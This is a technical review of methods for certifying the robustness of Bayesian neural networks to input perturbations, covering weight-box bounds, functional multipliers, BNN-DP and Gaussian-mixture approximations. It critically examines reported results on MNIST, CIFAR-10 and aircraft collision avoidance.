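Most of the improvement on the one-layer networks comes from letting the boxes grow. Following the gradient adds only one or two points there, but 8.5 points on CIFAR-10. Computing the gradients lengthened the run by at most 3.3%.

The perturbations are small. MNIST images have 256 grey levels, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, one level is about 0.004. A perturbation of 0.025 is about six levels. A perturbation of 0.001 is a quarter of a level, which is too small to turn one image into another in the usual 8-bit format. For the largest network, none of the methods certifies anything even at 0.001.

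The CIFAR-10 row is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain its perturbation of 0. If the value is literally 0, T contains only the original image, and P_safe is the probability that a sampled network classifies that image correctly. The 35.6% would then not measure robustness to adversarial changes. If 0 is a rounded or misprinted value, the bound covers some small perturbation of unknown size. The comparison between the three methods is valid in both cases. The network's five convolutional layers have fixed weights and only its last three layers are Bayesian, so the row is not evidence about fully Bayesian convolutional networks.

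Batten and colleagues also sampled 50 networks for each estimate and checked each one with IBP. For most of the BNNs, the share that passed was still higher than the certified bound. The gap between the bound and the true P_safe may be even larger, because IBP fails to prove some safe networks safe. Batten and colleagues suggest replacing bound propagation with a tighter verifier. That would help where loose output ranges stop a box from growing, but not in cases like the sum of 400 weights, where the bound is loose because of the box's shape.

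### Bounds near 0 or 1

For a single image, the bound is usually close to 0% or 100%. It was below 0.1% or above 99.9% for 89.1% of the correctly classified images in the 1x256 network and 68.6% of those in the CIFAR-10 network.

Part of the reason is that the probability a box holds rises sharply over a narrow range of widths. For the 1x128 network, which has about 102,000 weights, a centred box of ±4 standard deviations holds 0.2% of the probability, one of ±4.5 holds 50%, and one of ±5 holds 94%. A box that stops growing slightly too early therefore certifies almost no probability. PIE's results on MNIST fit this pattern, as it took 8 steps to reach a meaningful bound and at most 13 to reach its maximum. The sharp rise also explains why stretching boxes slightly can greatly increase the bound for a borderline image. On one CIFAR-10 image, the bound was 36.5% without gradient guidance and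 97.8% with ρ = 0.2.

The other reason is that the six MNIST networks from the 2020 paper are barely random. Batten and colleagues report that the networks' weights have standard deviations of about 10⁻⁵. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of 784 pixels with values of at most 1, so a typical draw changes its input by at most 0.0003. By comparison, an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.025 can shift the same input by about 1 if the weights have an average size of 0.05. Nearly all networks drawn from such a posterior compute essentially the same function, so either all of them are safe on T or none is.

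This makes the boxes easy to certify, because even moving all 784 weights to the end of a ±5 box changes the unit's input by less than 0.04. But the verifier is then solving almost the same problem as for an ordinary network with fixed weights, so the average in the table is close to the percentage of images on which that network is provably robust. A value of 58% for the 1x128 network therefore means that the fixed-weight network is provably robust on about 58% of images, not that 42% of the sampled networks fail on a typical image.

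To test less extreme cases, Batten and colleagues trained the 2x50 and 2x150 networks with standard deviations of about 10⁻³, which is still very little uncertainty. Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are zero in every training image, so the data contain no information about the first-layer weights attached to them. The exact posterior of those weights is therefore the same as the prior, which here has a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can change these pixels, so the weights matter for safety. The bounds are valid for q, but they would probably be much lower for a posterior that reflected this uncertainty.

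### The study of 1.8 million aircraft encounters

The largest set of reported bounds, for horizontal collision avoidance, comes from the 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues. The system consists of 40 BNNs, each with one hidden layer of 125 units, and its possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. They divided the whole input space into about 1.8 million small boxes and computed a lower and an upper bound on P_safe for each, with S requiring the correct advisory. They call a region certified safe if P_safe is above 0.98 and certified unsafe if it is below 0.05. Computing all the bounds took 61 hours.

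| Correct advisory | Safe (%) | Unsafe (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 77.9 | 21.1 | 0.9 |
| Weak left | 79.3 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Weak right | 79.7 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| Strong left | 53.4 | 34.0 | 12.5 |
| Strong right | 55.0 | 37.0 | 7.9 |
| All regions | 74.0 | 20.6 | 5.9 |

The bottom row adds up to 100.5% because the underlying counts exceed the stated total by about 11,000. Almost all of the excess is in the row for strong left turns, whose percentages match a total of 189,763 regions, not the 178,853 in the paper. Correcting that total gives bottom-row shares of 73.6%, 20.5% and 5.9%, so the misprint has little effect on the results.

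Wicker and colleagues compare the 74% with the system's accuracy of 92% and conclude that roughly 18% of its decisions are correct but not robust. Since some of the undecided regions may be safe, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 18%. The comparison is still a good reason to check regions as well as single points. Results are worst for strong turns, and Wicker and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contain fewer examples of them.

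Some regions will be unsafe in this design however good the BNN is. If two neighbouring regions have different correct advisories, a network that is safe on both must give the two advisories exactly equal scores all along their common face. Under a Gaussian q this has probability zero, so the two values of P_safe add up to at most 1, and at most one of the regions can be certified safe. The 20.6% therefore includes regions where the network switches advisories almost exactly where it should.

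A more serious problem is that the reported bounds are inconsistent with the stated settings. Each bound uses five sampled boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs has 1,255 weights. The paper's introduction mentions about 5,000, which would make the mismatch worse. With 1,255 weights, a box of this width centred on the mean contains 0.9876¹²⁵⁵, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, of the probability. Five boxes contain less than one millionth even in the best case, and boxes around random draws contain about 10⁻⁴⁴ each on average. Yet the study reports lower bounds above 0.98 for 1.3 million regions and upper bounds below 0.05 for 375,000, which would require unsafe boxes with a total probability above 0.95. Even a single centred box would need a margin of about 4.3 standard deviations to contain 0.98 of the probability.

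The same mismatch appears in the paper's regression experiments, which use ten boxes of ±2 standard deviations. One network predicts the strength of concrete from eight inputs with 100 hidden units, so it has 1,001 weights, and ten such boxes hold less than 10⁻¹⁹ of the probability. The paper nevertheless reports that P_safe is certifiably above 0.7 for input changes of up to about 0.03, and certifiably below 0.7 from about 0.06. For a second dataset, on the output of a power plant, the two radii are about 0.18 and just under 0.32. (The text calls the concrete network the more robust of the two, but these radii point the other way.)

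Wicker and colleagues don't explain, in the paper or its appendices, how so few boxes of this width reach such values. The results may still be close to the truth. In one appendix, they attack an MNIST network and record the radius at which the estimated P_safe falls below 0.5. This radius always lay between their certified safe and unsafe radii, which is statistical evidence for the results but not proof. Until someone reproduces the bounds with settings that can produce them, the 74% and the 21% are best treated as reported figures and not as certificates.

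In the 2024 version of the paper, Wicker and colleagues report an average lower bound of about 0.8 over 1,000 test inputs for a collision-avoidance network of the same size, using a single box with a suitable margin. By the same arithmetic, a bound this high is possible if the margin is at least 3.7 standard deviations.

### Training for higher bounds

That bound of 0.8 also depended on the training method. In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) modify the likelihood to account for the worst perturbation in a small ball around each training input. This gives less posterior probability to weights that fit the data but are easy to attack.

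On MNIST, robust training makes a large difference to the bounds. With ordinary training, the 2024 paper reports lower bounds above 0.7 for networks with one hidden layer at a perturbation of 0.001, but much lower ones for deeper networks. With robust training, the bounds start to fall only when wide networks reach three layers, even though the perturbation is 30 times as large. The bounds also depend on how the posterior is approximated. One form of variational inference gave consistently lower bounds than two others, and Wicker and colleagues suspect that its posterior has a higher variance. That would fit the way the bounds are computed from boxes, which gives lower values when the posterior keeps more uncertainty about the weights.

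Robust training can raise a BNN's certified bound both by increasing P_safe itself and by making the network easier to verify. An overconfident posterior can also raise the bound without improving the predictions, so selecting BNNs by their certified bounds can favor overconfident ones.

Another option is to accept a probabilistic guarantee. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, use sampling and optimisation to enclose the outputs of a BNN in a polytope with such a guarantee. Like the estimates from sampled networks, this avoids filling the weight space with boxes.

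### From a certificate to a secure system

Even a tight bound on P_safe would not show how much protection it offers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate for a classifier normally shows that no input within some distance changes the predicted class, but not that the predicted class is right. An image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, in which case the nearest image that changes the class may be one with the correct label. In their extreme example, a useless classifier that gives every input the same answer with a confidence of 0.75 gets a certificate everywhere.

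This applies to P_safe whenever S comes from the network's prediction, as in the 2020 MNIST tests. Researchers can use the true label in a test, but an operator who receives a new image doesn't know it.

The certificate is still useful to that operator. Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, and the operator certifies a region of radius ε around the image that arrives. The original image lies in this region, so every safe network gives both images the same label, and any mistake it makes is one it would also have made on the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant against an attacker with a known limit, so the disagreement is about whether the limit is realistic. For the two-layer MNIST networks from 2020, the certified radius is 0.001, while Batten and colleagues used 0.05 when they attacked the same networks. Rotating an image slightly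 can also change many pixels by much more than either figure.

Cullen and colleagues also worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other protections, and that an attacker who can see the certificates learns which inputs are not worth trying. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The main objection applies less to collision avoidance, because the designers know the correct advisory for each region in advance and can verify all the regions before the system flies. The certificate then covers correctness as well as stability, but it assumes that the sensors report the true positions of the two aircraft. If an attacker feeds the system a false position in another certified region, the network will very probably give the correct advisory for that position, even if it is wrong for the true one.

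## Certifying the prediction averaged over the weights

Most BNNs decide from an average over all their networks, so their users need a certificate of decision robustness, the property that the averaged prediction stays in S for every input in T. In regression, this means finding the range of the mean output over T. In classification, it is enough to show that the averaged probability of the right class exceeds that of every rival throughout T. Both tasks require bounds on

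E[ h(f^w(x)) ] for every x in T,

where E is the average over q, and h is the output itself, a class probability or the difference between two class probabilities. The average has no simple formula, and the bound has to cover infinitely many inputs.

### Averaging the worst value in each box

The weight boxes that bound P_safe can also bound this average, as Wicker and colleagues show in their 2023 paper. Suppose the boxes do not overlap, box i has probability mᵢ, and bound propagation shows that h is at least lᵢ for every input in T and every weight vector in the box. Let m be the total probability of the boxes. Nothing is known about the remaining weights, so the bound assumes that they all give h its lowest possible value, h_min. For every x in T,

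E[ h(f^w(x)) ] ≥ Σᵢ mᵢlᵢ + (1 − m) h_min.

The upper bound uses the highest values in the same way.

For a class probability, h_min is 0. Take three boxes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, in which the right class has probability at least 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The averaged probability of the right class is then at least 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.70. This exceeds 1/2, so the averaged prediction is the right class everywhere in T. The third box contributes 0.04 here, but it would add nothing to a bound on P_safe if S required the right class to have probability above 1/2.

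Even if every box gave the right class a probability of 1, the bound could not exceed m. The boxes therefore need to hold more than half of the posterior, which is difficult in a large network. In regression, outputs are usually unbounded, so h_min is minus infinity. Under a Gaussian q, the formula then gives no bound, however little probability lies outside the boxes.

The bound is also looser because it takes the worst input separately for each box. In the earlier example, three classifiers each err on a different one of three inputs. Each classifier's lowest probability for the right class is 0, so the bound is 0, although the averaged probability is 2/3 at every input. Smaller boxes would not help, but splitting T and computing the bound separately for each input would give 2/3 each time.

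### Multipliers that are functions

Berrada and colleagues avoid dividing up the weight space. In their general formulation, a network turns a distribution p₀ over inputs into a distribution φ(p₀) over outputs, and the specification is

ψ(φ(p₀)) ≤ 0 for every p₀ in a set P₀,

where ψ assigns a number to each output distribution. For decision robustness, P₀ contains one distribution for each x in T, which puts all its probability on x. For each rival class, ψ is the averaged probability of the rival minus that of the right class. (The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign.)

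Any upper bound on ψ that is at most zero proves the specification. Lagrangian duality is a standard way to get upper bounds for an ordinary network. It treats each layer's output as a free variable and adds a multiplier times the mismatch between this variable and what the layer would compute. The mismatches are zero for the true values, so the maximum over the free variables is at least the true maximum, whatever the multipliers are. This bound is easier to compute because the problem splits into one small maximisation per layer.

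In a network with random weights, a layer's output has a distribution, so the constraint has to match two distributions at every possible value y. This takes one multiplier for each y, which makes the multiplier a function λ(y). Let c be the final score whose average we want to bound, let xₖ be the activations in layer k, and let E[ · | xₖ] be the average over the random weights that lead from layer k to the next. The dual is

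g(λ) = max over x_K of { c(x_K) − λ_K(x_K) }
+ Σ from k = 1 to K − 1 of max over xₖ of { E[λₖ₊₁(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ] − λₖ(xₖ) }
+ max over x₀ in T of E[λ₁(x₁) | x₀].

The main theorem is that g(λ) is at least the true maximum for any choice of the functions λ. For a fixed input x₀, suppose each term is averaged over the true distribution of the activations. Every λ then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum is exactly E[c]. Replacing each average with a maximum cannot lower the sum.

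The theorem also gives the best multipliers:

λ_K(x) = c(x), and λₖ(x) = E[λₖ₊₁(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ = x].

With these functions, every term is zero except the last, which equals the true maximum. The best λₖ(x) is therefore the expected final score, given that layer k has activations x. Computing this function exactly is intractable in general, because it would solve the original problem. Berrada and colleagues instead search a simple family of functions, mostly linear ones.

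The paper illustrates the idea with a single variable. Let X₀ be random in [−1, 1] with mean 0 and variance 1. Given X₀, X₁ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean X₀² and variance 1, truncated to [0, 1]. The goal is to find an upper bound on the average of exp(−X₁). The worst case, X₁ = 0, gives a bound of 1. A linear multiplier replaces exp(−x) with a straight line that lies above it on [0, 1]. The best such line is 1 − 0.632x, which joins the two ends of the curve, so the average is at most 1 − 0.632 E[X₁]. The paper takes E[X₁] to be the average of X₀², which is 1, and gets a bound of about 0.37.

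This last step is wrong, because truncating the normal distribution changes its mean. The variance of X₀ can only be 1 if X₀ is always −1 or 1, so X₁ follows a normal distribution centred on 1 and truncated to [0, 1]. Its mean is 0.54, which makes the linear bound 0.66. The true average is exp(−½), or about 0.61, so 0.37 is not a valid upper bound. The corrected example still supports the method, since 0.66 is much closer to the true average than 1 is.

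Linear multipliers have a practical advantage in a network. The average of a linear function depends only on the mean weights, so each middle term splits into separate problems for the individual units, and these have explicit solutions. In the earlier network f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), suppose x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the weights are independent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. If each weight may vary by three standard deviations, interval propagation gives outputs from 0.44 to 1.86. Linear multipliers give bounds of 0.9 and 1.1 on the mean output, and these are exact because the hidden unit is always on.

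The last layer is harder because c contains the softmax function. Berrada and colleagues solve it by checking every combination in which each class score is at its lowest value, at its highest value or in between. Ten classes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases, which can be checked in parallel within milliseconds. A gradient method adjusts the multipliers. They don't have to be optimal, because any multipliers give a valid bound as long as the final evaluation of g(λ) is exact or an overestimate.

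### The assumption of bounded layers

Each maximum in the dual runs over a box of possible activations, so the method assumes that every layer's output is bounded with probability 1. Gaussian weights violate this assumption because they can take any value. Berrada and colleagues therefore truncate each weight's distribution at three standard deviations from its mean, so their certificates apply to the BNN with truncated weights.

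Under the original posterior, all 102,000 weights of their smallest MNIST classifier fall in this range with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰, so practically every network drawn from it has some weight that the certificate does not cover. The averaged prediction may still be almost the same, since truncation leaves each weight's mean unchanged and lowers its standard deviation by only 1.3%, but these facts do not prove that it is.

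An operator can remove the discrepancy by deploying the truncated BNN, which only requires redrawing any weight that falls too far from its mean. Another option is to truncate at 5.3 standard deviations. All 102,000 weights then stay in range with probability 0.99, and the bound can assume the worst value for the remaining 1%, as with weight boxes. However, this widens the range of activations in every layer, which loosens the bound.

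### Results on digits

Berrada and colleagues tested six MNIST networks from the 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of the first 500 test images for which the averaged prediction is provably correct throughout T. The last column shows the accuracy under attack, an upper limit on what any method could certify.

| Network | Input change ε | LBP alone (%) | With multipliers (%) | Under attack (%) |
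|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x128 | 0.025 | 67.0 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| 1x256 | 0.025 | 66.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| 1x512 | 0.025 | 60.2 | 74.6 | 82.8 |
| 2x256 | 0.001 | 57.0 | 70.0 | 79.4 |
| 2x512 | 0.001 | 79.6 | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| 2x1024 | 0.001 | 39.4 | 42.4 | 74.8 |

For the 1x512 network, the multipliers raise the certified accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6%, which leaves about 8% of the images undecided. LBP alone takes about 16 seconds, and the multipliers add almost nine minutes. The result also depends on the activation ranges computed by bound propagation. With IBP ranges instead of LBP ranges, the certified accuracy falls to 57.0%.

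LBP alone treats the whole truncated posterior as one weight box. When it succeeds, every network in that posterior is safe, so P_safe is also 1. For the same network and ε, the best weight-box method of Batten and colleagues reached an average bound of only 37.3%. Truncation helps explain the difference, because a box of ±3 standard deviations contains almost none of the Gaussian posterior's probability but all of the truncated posterior's.

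Since these six networks are barely random, the improvement is mainly evidence that the multipliers handle the network's layers better than LBP does. It is weak evidence about posteriors with substantial uncertainty.

### Networks with dropout

Monte Carlo dropout satisfies the assumption of bounded layers without truncation, because a random mask either keeps a unit or sets it to zero. A layer of 128 units has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible masks, which is too many to enumerate. With linear multipliers, the calculation depends only on the mean, so enumeration is unnecessary. If a unit stays on with probability r, its mean contribution is r times its contribution when it is on.

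Suppose a class score is the sum of contributions from 100 units. Each unit contributes 0.1 when it is on, and each stays on with probability 0.8, so the mean score is 8. Bound propagation must allow for the mask that switches off all 100 units and gives a score of 0, although its probability is about 10⁻⁷⁰.

Berrada and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with dropout in a single late layer, at a rate of 0.5 in LeNet and 0.2 in VGG. The other layers were deterministic, so the results do not show how well the method works with dropout throughout a network.

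The task was to detect images unlike the training data. The detector flags an image as unfamiliar if the network's confidence, meaning its highest averaged class probability, is low. The attacker alters unfamiliar images to raise this confidence. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence than a random familiar one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses. To compute the certified AUC, each unfamiliar image's confidence is replaced by an upper bound that holds for every alteration in T.

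For the largest VGG network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against images from CIFAR-100, using multipliers instead of bound propagation raised the certified AUC from 0% to 29.5% at ε = 0.001. The AUC under attack was 67.4%, so the true value lies between these two figures. The improvement is large, but a certified AUC below 50% does not establish that the detector beats guessing. A small BNN trained on MNIST and tested against images from EMNIST did better. Its certified AUC rose from 55.4% to 65.0% at ε = 0.01, though it reached only 36.1% at ε = 0.05.

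A further experiment compared linear and richer multipliers on a deterministic network with random input noise. The noise distribution was unknown, but its size and tails were limited. Linear multipliers, which use only the mean of the noise, raised the certified AUC from 5.4% to 5.6%. Adding an exponential term to the first multiplier, which uses the limit on the tails, raised it to 23.2%.

The certificates for dropout concern the average over all masks, while a deployed system averages over a sample of them. If the system draws n fresh masks for each query, and the right class has a certified lead of t in averaged probability, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that a given rival class overtakes it is at most exp(−nt²/2). For a lead of 0.2 and 500 masks, this is about 0.00005. The bound assumes that the attacker chooses the input before the system draws the masks. If the system instead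 reuses a stored list of masks, its average is the output of one larger deterministic network, which an ordinary verifier can check.

### Working backwards through the layers

The formula for the best multipliers also suggests a more direct approach. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, view the layers as successive time steps of a random system, and bound the expected final output by dynamic programming, which solves such problems from the last step to the first. Let φ be the activation function, let z be the activations of a layer, and let Wₖ be the random weights, including biases, that lead from layer k to the next. Define

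V_K(z) = E[ h(W_K(z, 1)) ],
Vₖ₋₁(z) = E[ Vₖ(φ(Wₖ₋₁(z, 1))) ].

The appended 1 multiplies the biases. The recursion ends with V₀(x), the averaged output at x. Apart from sign and numbering conventions, the functions Vₖ are the best multipliers of Berrada and colleagues. The algorithm here computes upper and lower bounds on each Vₖ and passes them back to the previous layer instead of searching for multipliers.

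The recursion works because Vₖ is an ordinary function with no randomness left in it. At each step, only the weights of one layer are random, and the method assumes that they are independent of the other layers' weights. For fixed activations z, the input to a unit is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so it is itself Gaussian, with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average output of a ReLU then has the formula

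μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ₀(μ/σ),

where Φ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a given value and φ₀ is its density. This function is convex in μ and σ. Any tangent plane is therefore a lower bound, and a plane through suitable corner points gives an upper bound.

No truncation is necessary, and deviations of different weights can cancel. Consider again a unit that adds up 400 weights, each now with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. The sum has mean 4 and standard deviation 0.2, so the average output of its ReLU is almost exactly 4. A weight box of ±5 standard deviations would let the sum range from −16 to 24.

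The formula is also better than a linear multiplier for a unit that is sometimes on and sometimes off. If the unit's input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 0.40. A linear multiplier must bound the ReLU from above with a straight line over the whole input range, which gives 1.5 if the range ends at three standard deviations and 2.5 if it ends at five. Covering more of the posterior therefore makes the bound of Berrada and colleagues looser.

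With several hidden layers, Vₖ is curved, and no useful linear bound holds over an unbounded space. Adams and colleagues split each layer's activation space into a box that holds most of the probability and the region outside it, and they use a separate linear bound in each. The region outside the box has little effect on the result because Gaussian tails shrink much faster than a linear function grows. Dividing the box further tightens the bounds, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of units. Two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all of their experiments.

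For classification, they divide the space of final class scores into regions and multiply the worst class probability in each region by the probability that the scores fall there. This has the same form as averaging over weight boxes, but the space they divide has only ten dimensions for a ten-class problem, whereas the weight space may have 100,000.

### How BNN-DP compares

Adams and colleagues did not run the weight-box method as a baseline. They argue that it measures a different kind of robustness, and that dividing up the weight space limits it to small networks or small variances. They compared their method experimentally with that of Berrada and colleagues, truncated at three or five standard deviations. The table gives the width of the certified range of the mean output (narrower is better) for BNNs trained on a robot-arm dataset (Kin8nm), averaged over 100 test inputs.

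| Network | Input change ε | BNN-DP | Multipliers, cut at 5 | Multipliers, cut at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x512 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 12.6 | 6.0 |
| 2x256 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 9,421 | 2,716 |
| 3x256 | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 3.4 million | 21.9 million |

BNN-DP is far tighter in every row and covers the whole Gaussian posterior, but its bounds also loosen quickly with depth, as the last row shows. In that row, the multipliers give a wider range for the narrower truncation. This could not happen with the best multipliers, because those for the wider truncation can be reused for the narrower one and give a bound at least as good. The search had evidently not converged, and a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap with BNN-DP.

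The MNIST comparison used the largest ε at which the decision is provably constant, so larger is better. With one hidden layer of 512 units, BNN-DP reached 0.0131 on average, compared with 0.0073 for multipliers truncated at three standard deviations. With three hidden layers of 64 units, the values were 0.0032 and 0.0016, respectively.

The ranking reversed for networks with convolutional layers. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, BNN-DP certified 0.00065 for a network with one such layer, while multipliers truncated at three standard deviations certified 0.00122. Both values are well below one grey level. Adams and colleagues attribute the reversal to the truncation, which leaves out more of the posterior as networks grow. BNN-DP was about 100 times faster, taking a few seconds rather than several minutes.

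The recursion, like the multipliers, can handle HMC samples and dropout if the BNN's prediction is a weighted average of finitely many deterministic networks. It then bounds that average layer by layer.

### Approximating the whole output distribution

The methods so far bound one average at a time. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) approximates the entire output distribution by a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of Gaussian distributions, and proves a bound on the error in 2-Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest root mean square distance that can be achieved by pairing draws from one distribution with draws from the other.

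The algorithm approximates the output distribution one layer at a time, starting from the input. With Gaussian weights, the first layer's output is exactly Gaussian. The algorithm replaces this distribution with a finite set of points, each assigned the probability of the region closer to it than to any other point. It passes each point through the activation function and the next layer, whose random weights turn the point into a new Gaussian. The result is a Gaussian mixture with one component per point. The algorithm merges similar components to limit their number, then repeats the process for the next layer.

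If eₖ is the error limit at layer k, then e₁ = 0 and

eₖ₊₁ = Lₖ (eₖ + merging error + discretisation error),

where Lₖ limits how far the activation function and the next layer can stretch distances, in a root-mean-square sense over the random weights. For a single Gaussian variable and N evenly spaced points, the discretisation error is roughly proportional to √(ln N)/N, so doubling the number of points almost halves it. The total limit can be as small as the user likes, but the number of points may grow exponentially with the width of a layer. In practice, most of the variance lies in a few directions, and the algorithm concentrates the points there.

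Adams and colleagues report errors relative to the root-mean-square size of the approximate output. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 units, the error estimated from samples was 0.0006 and the proved limit was 0.053. With two hidden layers, the estimate was 0.0013 and the limit was 0.449, about 350 times as large. The limit is loose largely because it multiplies the factors Lₖ, as if every layer stretched the error as much as it can.

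Dropout networks are harder to approximate because their masks produce many separate clusters of outputs. For one hidden layer of 64 units, the estimated error was 0.275 and the proved limit 0.944. Raising the number of components from 10 to 10,000 lowered the limit to 0.357. For a CIFAR-10 network that combines dropout layers with a Bayesian one, the limit was about 180, which is uninformative because always predicting zero would give a relative error of roughly 1.

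Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, address one source of this looseness. They allow general nonlinear functions and replace the single worst stretching factor with local bounds around each point. Where the function is steep but the distribution has little probability, they use a constant limit on the change, weighted by that small probability. For the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the global factor is 0.25, but 0.13 is enough for distances measured from the point x = 5. They also allow the input distribution to be known only to within some Wasserstein distance, which matters when errors accumulate over many steps.

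### From a Wasserstein error to a probability

If the Wasserstein distance between the output distributions of the BNN and the mixture is e, their mean outputs differ by at most e. A class probability changes by at most 0.354 times the distance the score vector moves, so a Wasserstein error of 0.2 in the scores changes each averaged class probability by at most 0.071. This bound is enough to certify the BNN's decision at any input where the mixture gives the right class a large enough lead.

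Two distributions can be close in Wasserstein distance and still give a set S very different probabilities. Suppose the true output is always 0, the approximation is always −0.001, and S contains the outputs that are at least 0. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.001, but S has probability 1 under the true distribution and 0 under the approximation.

A margin solves this problem. Let S_δ contain the outputs that remain in S after any move of length up to δ. If a draw from the approximation lies in S_δ while its partner from the true distribution lies outside S, the two are more than δ apart. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most (e/δ)². Therefore

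Prob(true output in S) ≥ Prob(approximate output in S_δ) − (e/δ)².

With e = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the loss is 0.01, so if the approximate output is in S_δ with probability 0.98, the true output is in S with probability at least 0.97. With e = 0.449, the same margin gives no information, and keeping the loss at 0.01 would require a margin of about 4.5.

### Which methods also bound P_safe

Weight boxes give both lower and upper bounds on P_safe because every network in an accepted box is certified as safe or unsafe on T. The other methods average over the weights before they consider all the inputs, so they lose the information about which network fails at which input. If many networks each fail at a different input, the average can be close to 1 at every input while P_safe is 0, so a certified average below 1 gives no lower bound on P_safe over a region.

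For a single input, the averaged prediction gives a lower bound on the share of networks that are safe. If the average probability of the right class is at least 0.95, and S requires a probability above 0.5, then at least 90% of the networks are safe at that input. With a smaller share, the average would be below 0.95 even if every safe network gave the class a probability of 1 and every unsafe one gave it 0.5.

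Functional multipliers and BNN-DP can bound P_safe from above. If the averaged probability of the right class is at most 0.2 at some input, then at most 40% of the networks can give that class a probability above 0.5 there, so P_safe is at most 0.4. Both frameworks also allow h to be 1 when the output lies in S and 0 otherwise, though neither paper tests this choice. The average of h is then the probability of a safe output at x, and a lower bound that holds for all x in T certifies the pointwise safety probability.

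The Gaussian mixture gets closer to P_safe because it can describe the joint distribution of the outputs at several inputs. With a suitable margin, it bounds the probability that one sampled network is safe at every input on a finite list, which again gives an upper bound on P_safe. A lower bound would also require controlling each network's outputs between the listed inputs, and even a grid with just two values per pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ points for an MNIST image. Adams and colleagues leave approximations that hold on a whole input region to future work.

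## When the inputs are random instead of the weights

So far, chance has picked the weights and an attacker has picked the input. In many applications the weights are fixed and the input varies by chance, for example because a sensor adds noise to its readings. If the input X has a known distribution, the random-input safety probability of an ordinary network f is

Prob over X ( f(X) ∈ S ).

When the inputs are random, the safety probability is the probability of the set of safe inputs, just as P_safe is the probability of the set of safe weights. The input is drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary, so an unsafe input lowers the probability only in proportion to how often it occurs. In P_safe, a single unsafe input in T is enough to make a network count as unsafe.

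A network can therefore have a high safety probability on random inputs and still be unsafe in the deterministic sense. Suppose f(x) = x, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and S contains the outputs up to 0.999. The random-input safety probability is 0.999. But an attacker who can choose any input between 0 and 1 can pick 1, which gives an output outside S, so P_safe for this fixed network is 0.

The gap grows with the number of inputs. In the earlier example of a unit with 3,072 inputs, an attacker can lower the sum by 9.6, while changes with random signs typically shift it by 0.17. If the output is unsafe once the sum falls by 1, random signs cause a failure with probability below one in ten million.

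Papers use the name "probabilistic robustness" for both measures. Wicker and colleagues (2023) use it for P_safe, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, use it for the probability that a prediction stays correct under random noise. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, list another version, a yes-or-no property that holds when the share of nearby inputs with a wrong prediction is below a chosen tolerance.

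### How trained networks score

PRBench covers 229 models on seven image datasets. The table gives percentages for three versions of one CIFAR-10 network. The noise columns give the average probability that a prediction stays correct when every pixel changes by a random amount up to the stated limit.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
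| Standard | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0.00 |
| With random noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 49.46 |

With standard training, about 90% of the correctly classified images have a random-input safety probability of at least 0.99, yet the attack succeeds on almost every image. Training with random noise raises the scores for noise but barely helps against the attack. Another method, which focuses training on the worst of several random perturbations, kept 33.45% accuracy under the attack in the table, but a different attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

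Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random noise "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. Their figures support this only in part. Their accuracy figures under noise count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and adversarial training leaves fewer of those. Multiplying these figures by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise. For noise up to 0.03, this share is 93.3% after training with random noise and 83.5% after adversarial training, so adversarial training is the worse choice for a system that faces only slight random noise. For noise up to 0.12, adversarial training does better, with 79.5% compared to 66.4%.

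### Sampling, and a first certified bound

Estimating the random-input safety probability is much easier than estimating P_safe. Each sample is a single input, and running the network on it once shows whether the output is safe. This requires no verifier, so the estimate avoids the bias an imperfect one would introduce. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 420,000 runs give the probability to within 0.003 with 99.9% confidence, which takes seconds for a small network. Plain sampling needs far more runs when failures are very rare, and Webb and colleagues introduced an estimator for that case in 2019.

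A certified bound is harder to get. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) notes that computing the exact probability is #P-complete for uniform inputs. This makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula.

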